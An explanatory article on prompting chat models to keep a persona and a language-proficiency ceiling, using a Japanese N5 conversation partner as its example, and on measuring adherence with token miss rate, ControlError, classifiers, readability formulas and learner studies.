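# Prompting a Chat Model to Keep a Persona and a Proficiency Level

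## What it means to give a chat model a persona and a proficiency limit

A chat model is a language model trained to answer messages in a conversation, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers adapt one to a particular use mainly by writing a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation begins and that the user usually does not see. A system prompt can assign a persona, which is a character or role for the model to adopt. It can also set a proficiency constraint, which is an instruction to keep the language of the replies, or the ability they display, at or below a stated level. Adherence is the degree to which the replies satisfy both the persona and the constraint. Most of the direct research comes from language teaching. Beginners often have nobody to practise with, and a chat model is available at any hour, but it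 is of little use to them if they cannot understand its replies.

Take a Japanese conversation partner for a first-year university student whose level is N5, the lowest of the five levels of the Japanese-Language Proficiency Test (JLPT). One sentence is enough to ask for it:

> You are Haruka, a cheerful student from Osaka; chat in Japanese with a first-year learner and stay at or below JLPT N5.

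The first half of the prompt sets the persona, and the last few words set the proficiency limit. The prompt is short because it only names the level and leaves the model to infer what that involves. A detailed prompt would add a description of N5, an example dialogue and a list of expressions the student already knows.

### How the prompt reaches the model

Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how software prepares a conversation for a chat model. The software labels every message with a role, traditionally system, user or assistant. A chat template, a small formatting program, then wraps each message in special markers and joins them into a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). For Haruka's first reply, the sequence would contain the system prompt and the student's greeting, and end with a marker that opens the assistant's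 turn. The model generates the reply from there, one token at a time, until it produces the marker that ends a turn.

The role labels vary slightly between model families. Google's Gemma models use system, user, model and tool, according to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026). The purpose of each role is fairly stable, though, and *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) assigns instructions, persona and behavioural constraints to the system message. Some providers also place their own instructions above the developer's, so Haruka's prompt may not have the highest priority in the conversation.

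The persona is text at the start of the same sequence that contains the student's messages. The model follows it only because it was trained to treat text in that position as instructions.

The model carries nothing over from one reply to the next. *Alignment Drift in CEFR-prompted LLMs for Interactive Spanish Tutoring* (Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan, 2025) explains that current systems are stateless, so the model processes the entire chat history again at each interaction. This let the researchers use a single loaded model as both tutor and student in their simulated lessons, swapping one chat history for the other between messages.

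So the system prompt is still present at the fortieth reply, provided the application keeps sending it. Long conversations can outgrow the space available, so the chat system in *Retrieval-augmented reasoning with lean language models* (2025) drops the oldest exchanges when necessary, but never the system prompt. The system prompt does become a smaller share of the text as the conversation grows. After an hour, Haruka's one sentence is followed by several pages of dialogue, about half of which the model wrote. If some of those earlier replies went above N5, the model now predicts its next reply partly from them. This may be one reason adherence tends to decay over a long conversation, an effect known as drift.

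### Why the default is near-native

Without a constraint, most models write at a near-native level, as Jin, Dugan and Callison-Burch (2025) observe in *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning*. The likeliest explanation is that language models first learn to predict the next token in a very large body of text, most of it written by fluent adults for other fluent adults. Jin and colleagues worked with a corpus of about 3.28 million sentences of Japanese web text, sorted by JLPT level. About 2.63 million (80%) are at N1, the hardest level, and 36,563 (about 1%) are at N5, the easiest. This corpus is not the training data of any particular chat model, so the figures are only an illustration, but a model that imitates ordinary web text will rarely produce a beginner-level sentence by chance.

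Later training on pairs of instructions and responses teaches the text predictor to answer questions, but it doesn't target beginners either. In *Grammar Control in Dialogue Response Generation for Language Learning Chatbots*, Glandorf, Cui and colleagues (2025) make the related point that general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT do not match their language to what a learner is ready to acquire.

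Researchers first controlled a chatbot's proficiency level by selecting among its replies. Chatbots for language learners had long relied on hand-written rules and pattern matching, which Tyen, Brenchley and colleagues (2022), in *Towards an open-domain chatbot for language practice*, aimed to replace with a chatbot that could talk about anything. Their system generated several candidate replies, predicted each one's level on the six-level European scale (CEFR) with a separately trained model, and sent the reply that scored best when this prediction was combined with the chatbot's own ranking. The chatbot needed no retraining, and human examiners judged this re-ranking particularly effective. *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development* (2025) later reused the procedure. Stowe, Ghosh and Zhao (2022), in *Controlled Language Generation for Language Learning Items*, instead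 trained a sentence generator on examples with CEFR labels. By 2023, researchers had begun to specify the level in the prompt. *Curriculum-Driven Edubot* (2023) gave the open model Vicuna a persona and a CEFR level in the same few lines, though its final chatbot was still fine-tuned. The 2025 studies then tested how far prompting alone could go with general-purpose models. Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan used Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and Jin and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4 Turbo. Newer models have since superseded all of these. Evidence from real beginners came late. Tyen, Caines and Buttery (2024), in *LLM chatbots as a language practice tool*, recruited 160 learners of English to talk to a BlenderBot model, but according to Jin and colleagues, none reported being at the lowest level.

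### The two scales

The Common European Framework of Reference for Languages (CEFR), which the Council of Europe published in 2001, divides proficiency into six levels from A1, for beginners, to C2. It defines each level by statements of what a person can do. The JLPT is an examination, with about 1.72 million applicants in 2024, and its levels run from N5 up to N1. Since December 2025 the score reports of candidates who pass have also shown a CEFR level for reference. The correspondence depends on the total score, out of 180, and the Japan Foundation's *CEFR level to be added for reference to JLPT score reports* (2026) gives it as follows:

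| JLPT level | Total score | CEFR level |
|---|---|---|
| N5 | 80 or more | A1 |
| N4 | 90 or more | A2 |
| N3 | 95–103 | A2 |
| N3 | 104 or more | B1 |
| N2 | 90–111 | B1 |
| N2 | 112 or more | B2 |
| N1 | 100–141 | B2 |
| N1 | 142 or more | C1 |

According to the official summaries in the JLPT's *N1-N5*, a learner at N5 can read typical phrases and sentences written in hiragana, katakana and basic kanji, and can pick out the necessary information from short, slow conversations. A learner at N4 can read about familiar daily topics in basic vocabulary and kanji, and can generally follow everyday conversation if people speak slowly. On the European scale, a learner at A1 can exchange simple personal details with a partner who talks slowly and is ready to help, and a learner at A2 can use brief everyday expressions to meet simple, concrete needs.

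Jin and colleagues matched N5 to a university course whose students have finished the first volume of the textbook *Genki* and started the second. That suggests that N5 fits the end of a first year better than the beginning, and that Haruka's limit would be too high for a student in the third week of class.

The correspondence covers only language knowledge, reading and listening, because the JLPT does not test speaking, writing or interaction. This gap matters for conversation, but less so for a partner like Haruka. The student has to read or hear whatever the model writes, so a comprehension scale is roughly the right one. The scale would still be a poor guide to how an N5 student talks.

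### Tutor and learner, and what to limit

These prompts give the model one of two roles. As a tutor, it speaks simply to someone with limited proficiency. As a learner, it pretends to be that person, for instance so a trainee teacher can rehearse a lesson. The difference is easy to miss because the same label, such as "A1" or "N5", can appear in both prompts. Haruka is a native speaker who uses simple language to help a friend and may understand everything the friend writes. A simulated first-year student should also make mistakes and sometimes fail to understand.

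Telling a model to play a language learner does not by itself limit its proficiency. The student in Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan's simulations had a persona but no proficiency limit, because its one-sentence prompt called it a student learning Spanish without stating a level. That was reasonable, since they were measuring only the tutor.

Tutors also differ. Jin and colleagues told theirs not to correct grammar mistakes and to let the student choose the topic. Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan told theirs to correct mistakes and explain them in detail, while writing only in Spanish and at the student's level. For an A1 student, these instructions conflict, because explaining a verb ending in detail usually takes words a beginner doesn't know.

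Within either role, a prompt may limit vocabulary, grammar or displayed knowledge. Vocabulary is the most familiar of these. In one of Jin and colleagues' sessions, the model told a beginner that it planned to go 海水浴 (sea bathing) with friends. The reply was otherwise easy, but the participant marked that word as one they did not understand. The model could probably have said "go to the sea" instead.

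A sentence made of easy words can still have difficult grammar. The verb 行く (to go) is on every beginner's list, but one of its forms is 行かせられたくなかった, "did not want to be made to go". The Council of Europe therefore keeps separate scales for range of vocabulary and for grammatical accuracy, and its description of general linguistic range at A1 mentions basic structures in one-clause sentences. Glandorf and colleagues built their chatbot on a much more detailed resource for English, the English Grammar Profile, which lists 1,222 grammar skills, each with a CEFR level, based on what learners wrote in examinations. "It's the biggest room in the house" illustrates an A2 skill, although none of its words is hard. Such a list can't be reused for Japanese, because the grammatical features that mark a level are particular to each language.

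The knowledge a persona displays is separate from the level of its language. Haruka can explain the rules of baseball in very short sentences without breaking any limit. But a model in the learner role fails if it gives an expert account of Japanese particles, even in suitably halting sentences. This failure, competence leakage, has no real counterpart in the tutor role.

### Why a level is hard to state

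Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan's tutor prompt told the model to keep everything in Spanish and to limit its grammar and vocabulary to A1. The first instruction was easy to enforce. Gemma and Llama sometimes added English translations for A1 students, and Qwen occasionally switched to Mandarin in the middle of a reply, but a simple language detector could find these sentences, and the researchers then had the model write the reply again. The A1 limit was harder to enforce because no detector can determine whether a text meets it. The researchers instead computed six different measures of the text, and the scores for different levels still overlapped.

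Difficulty is a matter of degree and a property of the whole reply, whereas each sentence is either in Spanish or not. Jin and colleagues point out that difficulty can be measured by vocabulary, sentence length, grammatical complexity or readability, and that a learner may follow one reply much better than another even when both have the same share of unknown words. An unfamiliar word in a passing remark may hardly affect the student, but the same word in a question Haruka has just asked can stop the conversation.

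The official scales do not remove the difficulty, because they describe people rather than text. *Towards Ontology-Based Descriptions of Conversations with Qualitatively-Defined Concepts* (2025) notes that the CEFR levels rest on qualitative and often subjective statements about a user's proficiency. It derives a definition for text from them, under which a B1 utterance is one that a person at exactly B1 could phrase. This definition works well when the model plays a learner, but less well when it plays a tutor, because what matters then is what the other person could understand.

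In the 2020 companion volume to its framework, the Council of Europe acknowledges the limits of its levels. It compares proficiency to a rainbow, a continuum that people divide into colours for convenience, and calls its descriptors "open-ended and incomplete". It adds that almost every learner's profile is uneven, so two students at A1 are unlikely to know the same things. C2, the highest level, is also an imprecise reference point for a near-native chatbot, because it does not stand for native-speaker competence.

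Although the JLPT is a test rather than a framework, its organisers stopped publishing lists of vocabulary, kanji and grammar when they revised it in 2010. The JLPT's *FAQ* explains that the goal of study is to communicate and that memorising items is not enough. The N5 word lists in circulation are therefore unofficial, including the study flashcards that Jin and colleagues used in their evaluation. When a prompt mentions N5, the model can draw only on what it learned from textbooks, websites and flashcards that roughly agree.

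The prompt writer also has to decide whether the proficiency level is a target or a ceiling. *Retcon* (2026) uses a target, instructing the model to write a turn whose English is "exactly" at a given CEFR level. Jin and colleagues use a ceiling, asking for language at or below the student's level. A ceiling is safer for a beginner, but a model can stay under it with useless replies. Haruka could stay within N5 by answering はい (yes) to everything, so Jin and colleagues also require the tutor's replies to be fluent and natural.

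## How to measure whether a reply stays within the level

The most direct check on one of Haruka's replies is to count the words that a student at N5 is unlikely to know. Jin and colleagues turned this into a measure called the token miss rate (TMR), the share of a reply's tokens that lie above the target level:

$$\text{TMR} = \frac{\text{tokens above the target level}}{\text{all tokens in the reply}}$$

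Japanese has no spaces between words, so the first step is to split the reply into tokens. Jin and colleagues did this with a program called Sudachi and discarded the punctuation. Next they reduced every token to its dictionary form, so that 行きました (went) would match the list entry 行く (to go). Finally they looked for an exact match for each token in five vocabulary lists, one per JLPT level, which they had compiled from study flashcards.

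Suppose Haruka writes 昨日、友達と海水浴に行きました (yesterday I went sea bathing with a friend). The sentence has eight tokens, not counting punctuation: 昨日, 友達, と, 海水浴, に, 行く, ます and た. If 海水浴 is on the N2 list and none of the others is above N5, the TMR is 1/8, or 12.5%. A longer reply with 3 difficult tokens out of 20 has a TMR of 3/20, or 15%.

TMR is cheap to compute and identifies the exact words that cause trouble. Its weaknesses come from the lookup and from the division.

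### What a word count misses

A token that appears on none of the lists counts as understood. This is harmless for particles, but rare words may be missing from the lists too. One reply in the study recommended Hokkaido's craft breweries and used the word 醸造所 (brewery). If no list contains it, the word lowers the TMR, because it adds to the total without adding to the misses. In the 20-token example, the rate falls from 15% to 5% if two of the three difficult words are unlisted.

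TMR also counts every missed word equally, however much the meaning depends on it. And because TMR is a proportion, padding lowers it. Adding 20 easy tokens to the 20-token reply halves the rate to 7.5%, but the student still meets three unknown words and has twice as much to read. Something similar happened in Jin and colleagues' simulated conversations with Qwen2.5-72B. One prompt had a lower TMR than another (14.4% against 15.7%) but produced longer replies (about 128 tokens against 104), which works out at roughly 18 difficult tokens per reply instead of 16.

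Word lists also ignore context. Another reply in the study used 足を運ぶ (literally "to carry one's feet"), which means to go somewhere in person. A student can know both words and still not understand the phrase. Words with several senses cause the same problem. In *Using the CEFR for Guiding LLMs in Lexical Complexity Prediction*, Riera Machin, Nohejl and Watanabe gave each English word the level of its easiest sense, so "run" counts as A1 even in a sentence about a machine running, where they consider it C1.

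The result also depends on which list the evaluator chooses. Riera Machin and colleagues compared three graded English lists on the 3,445 words they share, and all three gave the same level to only 507. The two lists that reflect expert judgement agreed fairly well with each other (a weighted kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but only moderately with a list based on word frequency (0.54 and 0.52). Since the JLPT has no official list, TMRs from different Japanese lists are not comparable either. The evaluator should avoid scoring a system with the same list the system used to choose its words. When Jin and colleagues had a program select the easiest of several candidate replies, they gave it a list derived from web text and kept the flashcard lists for the evaluation.

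Finally, an average over all levels understates the problem for a beginner, because a tutor aiming at N1, the top JLPT level, always scores 0%. There is no harder list, so no word can count as a miss. In the simulated conversations, the tutor targeted each of the five levels equally often. GPT-4 Turbo with a short prompt averaged 15.0% over all five, or about 18.8% over the four below N1 if the levels carried equal weight. The figure for N5 is probably higher still, because words from four harder lists count as misses there, while only N1 words do at N2.

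### Classifying the whole reply

A classifier takes the reply as a whole and predicts its level. ControlError, which Jin and colleagues adopted from earlier work, is the squared difference between the level *s* that the classifier assigns to a text *x* and the target level *t*:

$$\text{ControlError} = (s(x) - t)^2$$

With N5 as 1 and N1 as 5, a reply classified at 2.5 against a target of 1 has a ControlError of 1.5², or 2.25. Squaring gives large errors extra weight. If the target is N5, nine N5 replies and one N1 reply average 1.6, which is worse than the 1.0 average for ten N4 replies. Squaring also removes the direction of the error, so a tutor with a target of N3 scores 4 for replying at either N5 or N1. ControlError therefore penalizes replies below the target level, even when the prompt sets that level only as a maximum.

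TMR and ControlError can disagree completely. Suppose Haruka writes:

> 子どものとき、母に買い物に行かせられたくなかったです。
> (When I was a child, I didn't want my mother to make me go shopping.)

The nouns and the verb are all beginner vocabulary, and reducing words to dictionary form splits up the long verb ending that makes the sentence hard. If none of the pieces is on a harder list, the TMR is 0%. A classifier that recognises the grammar might place the sentence at N3, giving a ControlError of 4. By contrast, 海水浴は好きですか (do you like sea bathing?) has one difficult token out of five, so its TMR is 20%, but a classifier might well place such a simple question at N5, giving a ControlError of 0.

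A third option is to check grammar directly. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) steers English dialogue towards individual entries in the English Grammar Profile, such as the conditional formed with "if", the past simple and "would". A similar inventory for Japanese would make it possible to flag the shopping sentence and identify which structure was too hard.

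### How to build and check a classifier for conversation

ControlError is only as good as its classifier, and most training data for classifiers is unlike chat. Kogan, Schumacher and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ace-CEFR* that graded texts are typically hundreds of words long, while a conversational turn averages about ten. They assembled 890 short English passages, with a median length of 10 words, from sources including language models and anonymised conversations with learners. At least two experts, each with ten or more years' experience, independently labelled every passage on a scale from 1 (A1) to 6 (C2), and the researchers averaged their labels. The two main raters agreed closely (a weighted kappa of 0.89), although 8% of the labels were more than one level apart.

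Half the passages served for training and half for testing. The test score is the mean squared error, the average squared distance from the experts' label:

| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Always guessing the median level | 2.37 |
| PaLM 2-L, no examples | 1.45 |
| PaLM 2-L, 64 labelled examples | 0.98 |
| Linear model using word and sentence length | 0.81 |
| A human expert who had not labelled the data | 0.75 |
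| PaLM 2-L, separate prompts for words and phrases, three runs averaged | 0.48 |
| BERT, trained on the 445 passages | 0.44 |
| BERT, first trained on 10,000 texts labelled by PaLM 2-L | 0.37 |

BERT is a small language model that analyzes text rather than generating it. It takes about a tenth of a second per passage on an ordinary processor, which is fast enough to check replies before the application sends them. Its advantage over the human expert is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers had the experts reconsider the 20 worst predictions of each type of model and correct any labels that seemed wrong.

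A classifier with a mean squared error of 0.37 would report an average ControlError of about 0.37 even if every reply were exactly at the target level. Small differences in ControlError between systems may therefore be weak evidence of differences in their replies. Individual predictions can also be far off. The best BERT model rated the single word "hobby" at 3.23, though the experts had labelled it 1.

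Kogan and colleagues' labels give the level a learner would need to *produce* the text, which is probably higher than the level needed to understand it. The dataset is also only in English.

More recent classifiers are still weakest at telling neighbouring levels apart, which is the distinction a beginner needs. *CEFR Level Assessment across Languages and Text Granularities* (Matsumura and Arase, 2026) reports a macro-F1 (an accuracy score that gives each level equal weight, with 1 as the maximum) of 0.847 on English sentences, but only 0.655 on sentences from a 13-language collection. In English, at least 97% of predictions were within one level of either expert's label, and nearly all the mistakes were between neighbouring levels. These results suggest that the classifier is much better at telling A1 from B2 than A1 from A2. Part of the difficulty is that experts disagree about where A1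 ends. Of the 13,990 English training sentences, one annotator labelled 513 as A1 and the other only 77.

### Formulas, sentence structure and surprisal

Readability formulas are much older than classifiers and need no labelled replies. The Flesch formulas combine words per sentence with syllables per word. Jin and colleagues used JReadability, the Japanese counterpart, which is based on sentence length, word difficulty and syntax and gives higher scores to easier text.

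In Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan's simulated Spanish lessons, such formulas separated A1, B1 and C1 replies more clearly than the other measures did, but the scores don't correspond to learners' levels. On one formula, even the C1 replies averaged about 70, a score typical of text for Spanish schoolchildren. The researchers also caution that the original English formulas were meant for texts longer than a chat message.

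Short replies show the main weakness of judging level by features such as word and sentence length. Kogan and colleagues give the example of "The cat is here" and "His ire is epic", which have nearly the same word and sentence lengths, although the first is A1 and the second is C1 or C2. Combining several such features doesn't solve the problem. *Conversational Control with Ontologies for Large Language Models* (2026) assigns CEFR levels with a decision tree based on three readability formulas, vocabulary diversity, pronoun density and average word length, none of which measures whether a learner knows a word like "ire".

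Sentence length is unreliable on its own. *Readability Reconsidered* (Belem, Glenn and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic measures with human judgements on five English datasets. The correlation for average sentence length was 0.40 on one dataset and −0.15 on another, where longer sentences went with slightly easier texts. The best traditional measure was a count of difficult words, which on average did better than any established formula. The judgements concerned explanations and reading passages for general readers, but they support starting with vocabulary.

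Mean dependency distance measures sentence structure but not vocabulary. It is the average number of positions between each word and the word it depends on grammatically. In "The dog barked", both distances are 1, so the mean is 1. In "The dog that my neighbour bought barked", "dog" is five positions from "barked", and the mean rises to 2.5. The reader has to hold more in mind, although every word is easy. In Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan's study, the mean increased with the target level for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, but the pattern was unclear for Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B.

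Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model assigns to a text, usually averaged over its tokens. Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan found that A1 replies had the highest average surprisal and C1 replies the lowest, the opposite of what one would expect if surprisal rose with difficulty. The differences were small, and for Qwen they were not significant. Surprisal is better understood as a measure of how natural a text is to a language model, since a fluent newspaper sentence can be predictable and still far beyond a beginner. Jin and colleagues accordingly used perplexity, the exponential of average surprisal, to check fluency rather than difficulty.

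These features may do better in combination. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Language Difficulty in Dialogues with Linguistic Features*, averaged 11 of them into a score between 0 and 1. The 11 include four readability formulas, several measures of syntax and the share of words on two school vocabulary lists. A reply ending "do you like meat?" scored 0.08, and an ornate version ending "do you have an affinity for meat?" scored 0.81. Three expert teachers compared every pair of 100 English utterances, and the score correlated at 0.95 with the resulting ranking. This is close agreement about which of two utterances is harder, but it does not show that a particular learner would understand either of them.

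### Language models as judges

Asking another language model to rate a reply requires no training data and works in many languages. Belem and colleagues found that ratings by Llama 3.3 70B correlated more strongly with human judgements than any traditional measure did, at up to 0.73. But a high correlation only means that the judge puts texts in roughly the right order. A judge that rated every reply one level too low would still correlate perfectly with the experts, but it would pass A2 replies as A1.

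Models are less dependable at judging the level itself. In *Predicting Disagreement with Human Raters in LLM-as-a-Judge Difficulty Assessment* (Ehara, 2026), two models labeled the same 10,004 English sentences, with the CEFR descriptions in the prompt. GPT-OSS-120B placed 3,345 sentences at A2, about twice as many as Qwen3-235B (1,626), and it used C1 only 29 times and C2 once. The probability a model gave to its own label predicted disagreement with human raters only slightly better than guessing, with a score of 0.54 to 0.57, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

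How well a model judges reading level depends a good deal on its prompt. Grossman and Chen (2026), in *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment*, tested ten open models on 14 datasets. When asked only for a score on an arbitrary scale, the models they selected did no better on average than readability formulas (0.595 against 0.599, mostly correlations with human ratings). Adding the CEFR scale to the prompt raised the correlations of Aya Expanse 32B by 0.18 to 0.34 in French, Hindi, Arabic and Russian, but Llama 3.1 70B gained little or nothing in English. The improved ratings combined with a formula reached 0.74.

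Labelled examples are also worth including. They greatly improved PaLM 2-L in Kogan and colleagues' test, and they helped three of the four models that Riera Machin and colleagues asked to rate single English words. Adding CEFR descriptions usually made those word ratings worse. The best of the four models, GPT-4o-mini, reached a kappa of 0.67 with an expert list, a little below the agreement between the two expert lists. None of these studies tested a frontier model from 2026, so current models may be better judges. A developer would still need to check them against human labels.

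### What learners themselves understood

All these measures are proxies for whether a learner understood the reply, but researchers can also ask the learner directly. Jin and colleagues had six students of Japanese, five of them at N5 or N4, talk to Qwen2.5-72B under four methods of controlling difficulty. After each reply, the student highlighted every word or phrase they did not understand on a transcript and said whether they had understood the overall meaning. This produced 36 rated replies per method, 144 in all.

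The correlations with a reply *not* being understood were 0.78 for TMR, 0.40 for ControlError and −0.17 for JReadability. The JReadability correlation is weak but negative, as expected, since a higher score means easier text. ControlError could also be misleading when comparing whole methods. The method with the best ControlError (1.44) left 41.7% of replies not understood, while the method that scored 2.03 left only 16.7%.

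In this part of the study, the researchers calculated TMR by hand from the words the students had highlighted, without using the flashcard lists. The 0.78 therefore shows that students who marked many words as unknown also tended to say they hadn't understood the reply. That is good evidence that vocabulary matters, but it doesn't show that the lists identify the right words. The comparison also favoured TMR, because both judgements came from the same student at the same moment, while software calculated the other two measures. Calculating TMR from the lists for the same 144 replies and comparing it with the highlights would test whether the lists work.

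Having students mark transcripts is the only measure here that starts from actual learners, but it has limits. A student may think they know a word and be wrong, and six students can't represent every beginner. Stopping after each reply to mark the transcript also makes the conversation less natural.

### A minimum set of measures

For a partner like Haruka, four measures cover most of these gaps at a reasonable cost:

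1. TMR at the student's own level, with the name of the word list and the share of tokens that are on no list. It is cheap enough to run on every reply and shows which words to fix. The unlisted share indicates how far to trust it.
2. The number of tokens per reply. This reveals when a model has lowered its TMR by padding, and a beginner may struggle with a long reply even if every word is familiar.
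3. A level rating for the whole reply, from a classifier or a language model with labelled examples. This can catch difficult grammar that TMR misses. A teacher should first label a sample of perhaps 100 replies to test the rater, and the results should show how often replies were too hard as well as the average ControlError.
4. A small trial in which students at the target level mark unknown words and say whether they understood each reply. Even a few sessions can reveal that the word list or the rater is wrong for these students, and the students will also notice if Haruka has stayed within N5 by saying nothing of interest.

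## A short prompt against a detailed one: the direct comparison

A prompt like Haruka's can be one sentence or a page long. To compare the two approaches, Jin and colleagues wrote a short prompt and a detailed prompt for the same Japanese tutor, ran both in simulated conversations, and then had students talk to each version of the tutor.

### The two prompts

The two prompts share much of their wording. Both describe the model as a language tutor, a native speaker of about the user's age who acts as a conversation partner. The model should speak only Japanese, stay on whatever topic the user brings up, keep the conversation going, and not say goodbye before the user does. It should ignore small mistakes and respond to a serious grammar mistake by giving the corrected sentence without explanation. These shared instructions can't explain a difference in the results.

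What differs is the information about the level. For a student at N5, the two prompts compare as follows, in paraphrase:

| Part | Short prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the level | "Beginner" | "Beginner" |
| General instruction | Keep the user's level in mind and stay understandable | The same |
| Description of the level | – | Understands only very basic Japanese, very easy sentences in kana and basic kanji, and very short, slow conversations on everyday topics |
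| Example | – | A short dialogue at the user's level |
| Writing guideline | – | Use only very basic vocabulary and simple sentence structures |
| Reminder | – | The user is a learner, not a native speaker |
| Matching rule | – | If the user uses only simple expressions, do the same |
| Known-expressions list | – | A random sample of words at the level; use these and others that are no harder |

The researchers filled in the same template differently for each level. For N4, they called the level "pre-intermediate" and wrote a guideline that ruled out compound or abstract expressions. For N1, the guideline was to use advanced vocabulary and abstract expressions.

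Neither template mentions the JLPT or the label "N5". The short prompt gives the level only as "beginner", which could mean a student in the third week of class or one finishing a second textbook. Haruka's one-sentence prompt is more exact. Part of any benefit from the detailed prompt may come from defining "beginner", and a short prompt that named N5 might have had some of the same effect.

The researchers adapted the description from the JLPT's official summary and made the level sound lower. For N5, they changed "some basic Japanese" to "only very basic Japanese", "typical expressions" to "very easy expressions", and short conversations to "very short and easy" ones. Like the original, their version describes what the student can read and hear, and the separate writing guideline turns this into an instruction about what the model should produce.

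The known-expressions list contains 500 entries. By comparison, *About the JLPT* estimates the N5 vocabulary at about 800 words. That page is on the study site that was the source of the word lists the researchers used for scoring.

### Results in simulated conversations

The first test was a self-chat, in which one language model played the tutor and another played the student. The researchers varied the tutor's target level and the student's level independently. Five levels for each gave 25 pairs, and three topics per pair gave 75 dialogues for each prompt and model. The topics ranged from introducing oneself, for N5 students, to the ethics of regenerative medicine, for N1 students.

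| Tutor model | Prompt | TMR | ControlError | Tokens per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Short | 15.7% | 2.19 | 104 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Detailed | 14.4% | 1.89 | 128 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Short | 15.0% | 2.22 | 75 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Detailed | 13.7% | 1.92 | 73 |

The detailed prompt improved TMR by 1.3 percentage points and ControlError by 0.30 for both models, which makes it less likely that the improvement is an accident of one model. The improvement is small, though. GPT-4 Turbo's replies contained about 10 difficult tokens instead of 11, while Qwen's contained more than before because they were longer. Readability scores did not change consistently either, as Qwen's replies became slightly harder and GPT-4 Turbo's slightly easier. The extra instructions did not make the Japanese less fluent, since perplexity fell a little for both models.

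A tutor that ignored its target and always wrote at exactly N3 would have a ControlError of 2.0. It would be two levels off when the target was N5 or N1, one level off at N4 or N2, and correct at N3, so its squared errors would be 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, which average 2.0. Both models did slightly worse than this with the short prompt and slightly better with the detailed one. The classifier's mistakes inflate the models' scores, so the models were probably more sensitive to the target than this comparison suggests, but a drop from 2.2 to 1.9 still falls far short of reliable control.

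The averages are also of little use for judging Haruka's situation. Only 3 of the 75 dialogues paired a tutor aiming at N5 with a student at N5. In another 12, the tutor aimed at N5 while the student spoke at a higher level, sometimes about topics that nobody could discuss in N5 Japanese, such as regenerative medicine. Those dialogues are a demanding test of control, but few real beginners would raise such topics.

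The N1 guideline, which is meant to make the tutor's language *harder*, could also lower the average ControlError by moving replies to advanced students closer to N1. That wouldn't help beginners. This doesn't affect TMR, which is always zero at N1, and TMR improved less in relative terms (about 8 or 9%, against about 14% for ControlError).

### Results with students

For the second test, Jin and colleagues brought in the six students whose word-by-word judgements they also used to check the measures. Each session lasted about 45 minutes. The students spoke aloud, speech-recognition software transcribed their words for the model, and a synthetic voice read out the reply, which also appeared on screen. Each student had four six-round conversations, one for each way of controlling difficulty, including the short and detailed prompts. The researchers shuffled the order and did not tell students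 which version they were talking to. They set the tutor's target to the student's own level and used only Qwen2.5-72B, so the students did not test GPT-4 Turbo.

| Measure | Short prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds not understood | 60.6% | 41.7% |
| TMR, from the words students highlighted | 17.2% | 11.0% |
| How much the student could understand (1–10) | 5.17 | 5.50 |
| How effortful the conversation was (1–10) | 5.17 | 5.00 |
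| How natural the replies were (1–10) | 5.67 | 6.50 |

On the first two measures, the detailed prompt helped the students far more than it had helped in the simulations, and the share of unknown words fell by more than a third. The effect may be larger because nearly all the students were at N5 or N4, where there is most to gain, whereas a fifth of the dialogues in the simulated average have a TMR of zero by definition. It may also be larger because the students highlighted the words they didn't know, while the simulations relied on word lists.

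The questionnaires that students filled in after each conversation show much smaller differences. With six students, the rise in understanding from 5.17 to 5.50 amounts to two points across the whole group, for instance two people each giving a score one point higher. Effort changed by one point in total, and naturalness rose by five. The rise in naturalness is still slight, but it is some evidence against the worry that a tightly constrained tutor would sound stilted. It is hard to say why the students reported understanding many more individual replies but rated the conversations nearly the same. A learner who can't follow two rounds out of five may still remember the conversation as difficult.

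In one exchange, the model used vocabulary too hard for a beginner even with the detailed prompt. A student who identified as an absolute beginner said that the manga *Baki the Grappler* was about a ファイティングのトーナメント ("fighting tournament", in English loanwords) and that Baki was very strong. The model repeated this almost word for word, which was easy to follow, but then added that the 戦闘シーン (battle scenes) must be 迫力満点 (thrilling, or literally "full marks for power"). Neither expression is basic, though the prompt asked for only very basic vocabulary. With the short prompt, a student asked whether the model preferred television or films, and it replied that it liked television dramas because their stories move slowly and let the viewer get to know the characters deeply. A beginner could follow the start of the reply and its closing question, but the reason in between is considerably harder.

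Based on the students' highlighting, about 89% of the words were familiar under the detailed prompt, compared with about 83% under the short one. Jin and colleagues refer to a much-cited threshold of 95% for full comprehension, from the linguist Batia Laufer's 1992 work. Even with the detailed prompt, 11.0% of the words were unknown, more than twice the 5% that threshold allows.

### How much six students can show

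The percentages are less precise than they look because they come from few judgements. Six students with six rounds each should give 36 judgements per prompt. The detailed prompt's 41.7% matches 15 of 36, but the short prompt's figure falls between 21 of 36 (58.3%) and 22 of 36 (61.1%). It matches 20 of 33 (60.6%), so three judgements may be missing.

If those counts are right, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference is (author's calculation from the published percentages):

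$$0.606 - 0.417 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.606 \times 0.394}{33} + \frac{0.417 \times 0.583}{36}} \approx 0.19 \pm 0.23$$

The best estimate is that the detailed prompt reduced the share of rounds not understood by 19 percentage points. The data are compatible with effects ranging from a 42-point reduction to a 4-point increase, including no effect.

This interval is probably too narrow, because the formula treats every round as independent, but the rounds come in groups of six from the same person talking about the same topic. A student who finds the topic hard in the second round will probably find it hard in the third. If the correlation between rounds in a conversation were 0.2, a value chosen for illustration, each group of six would contain about as much information as three independent rounds. The interval would then run from an increase of about 14 points to a reduction of about 52.

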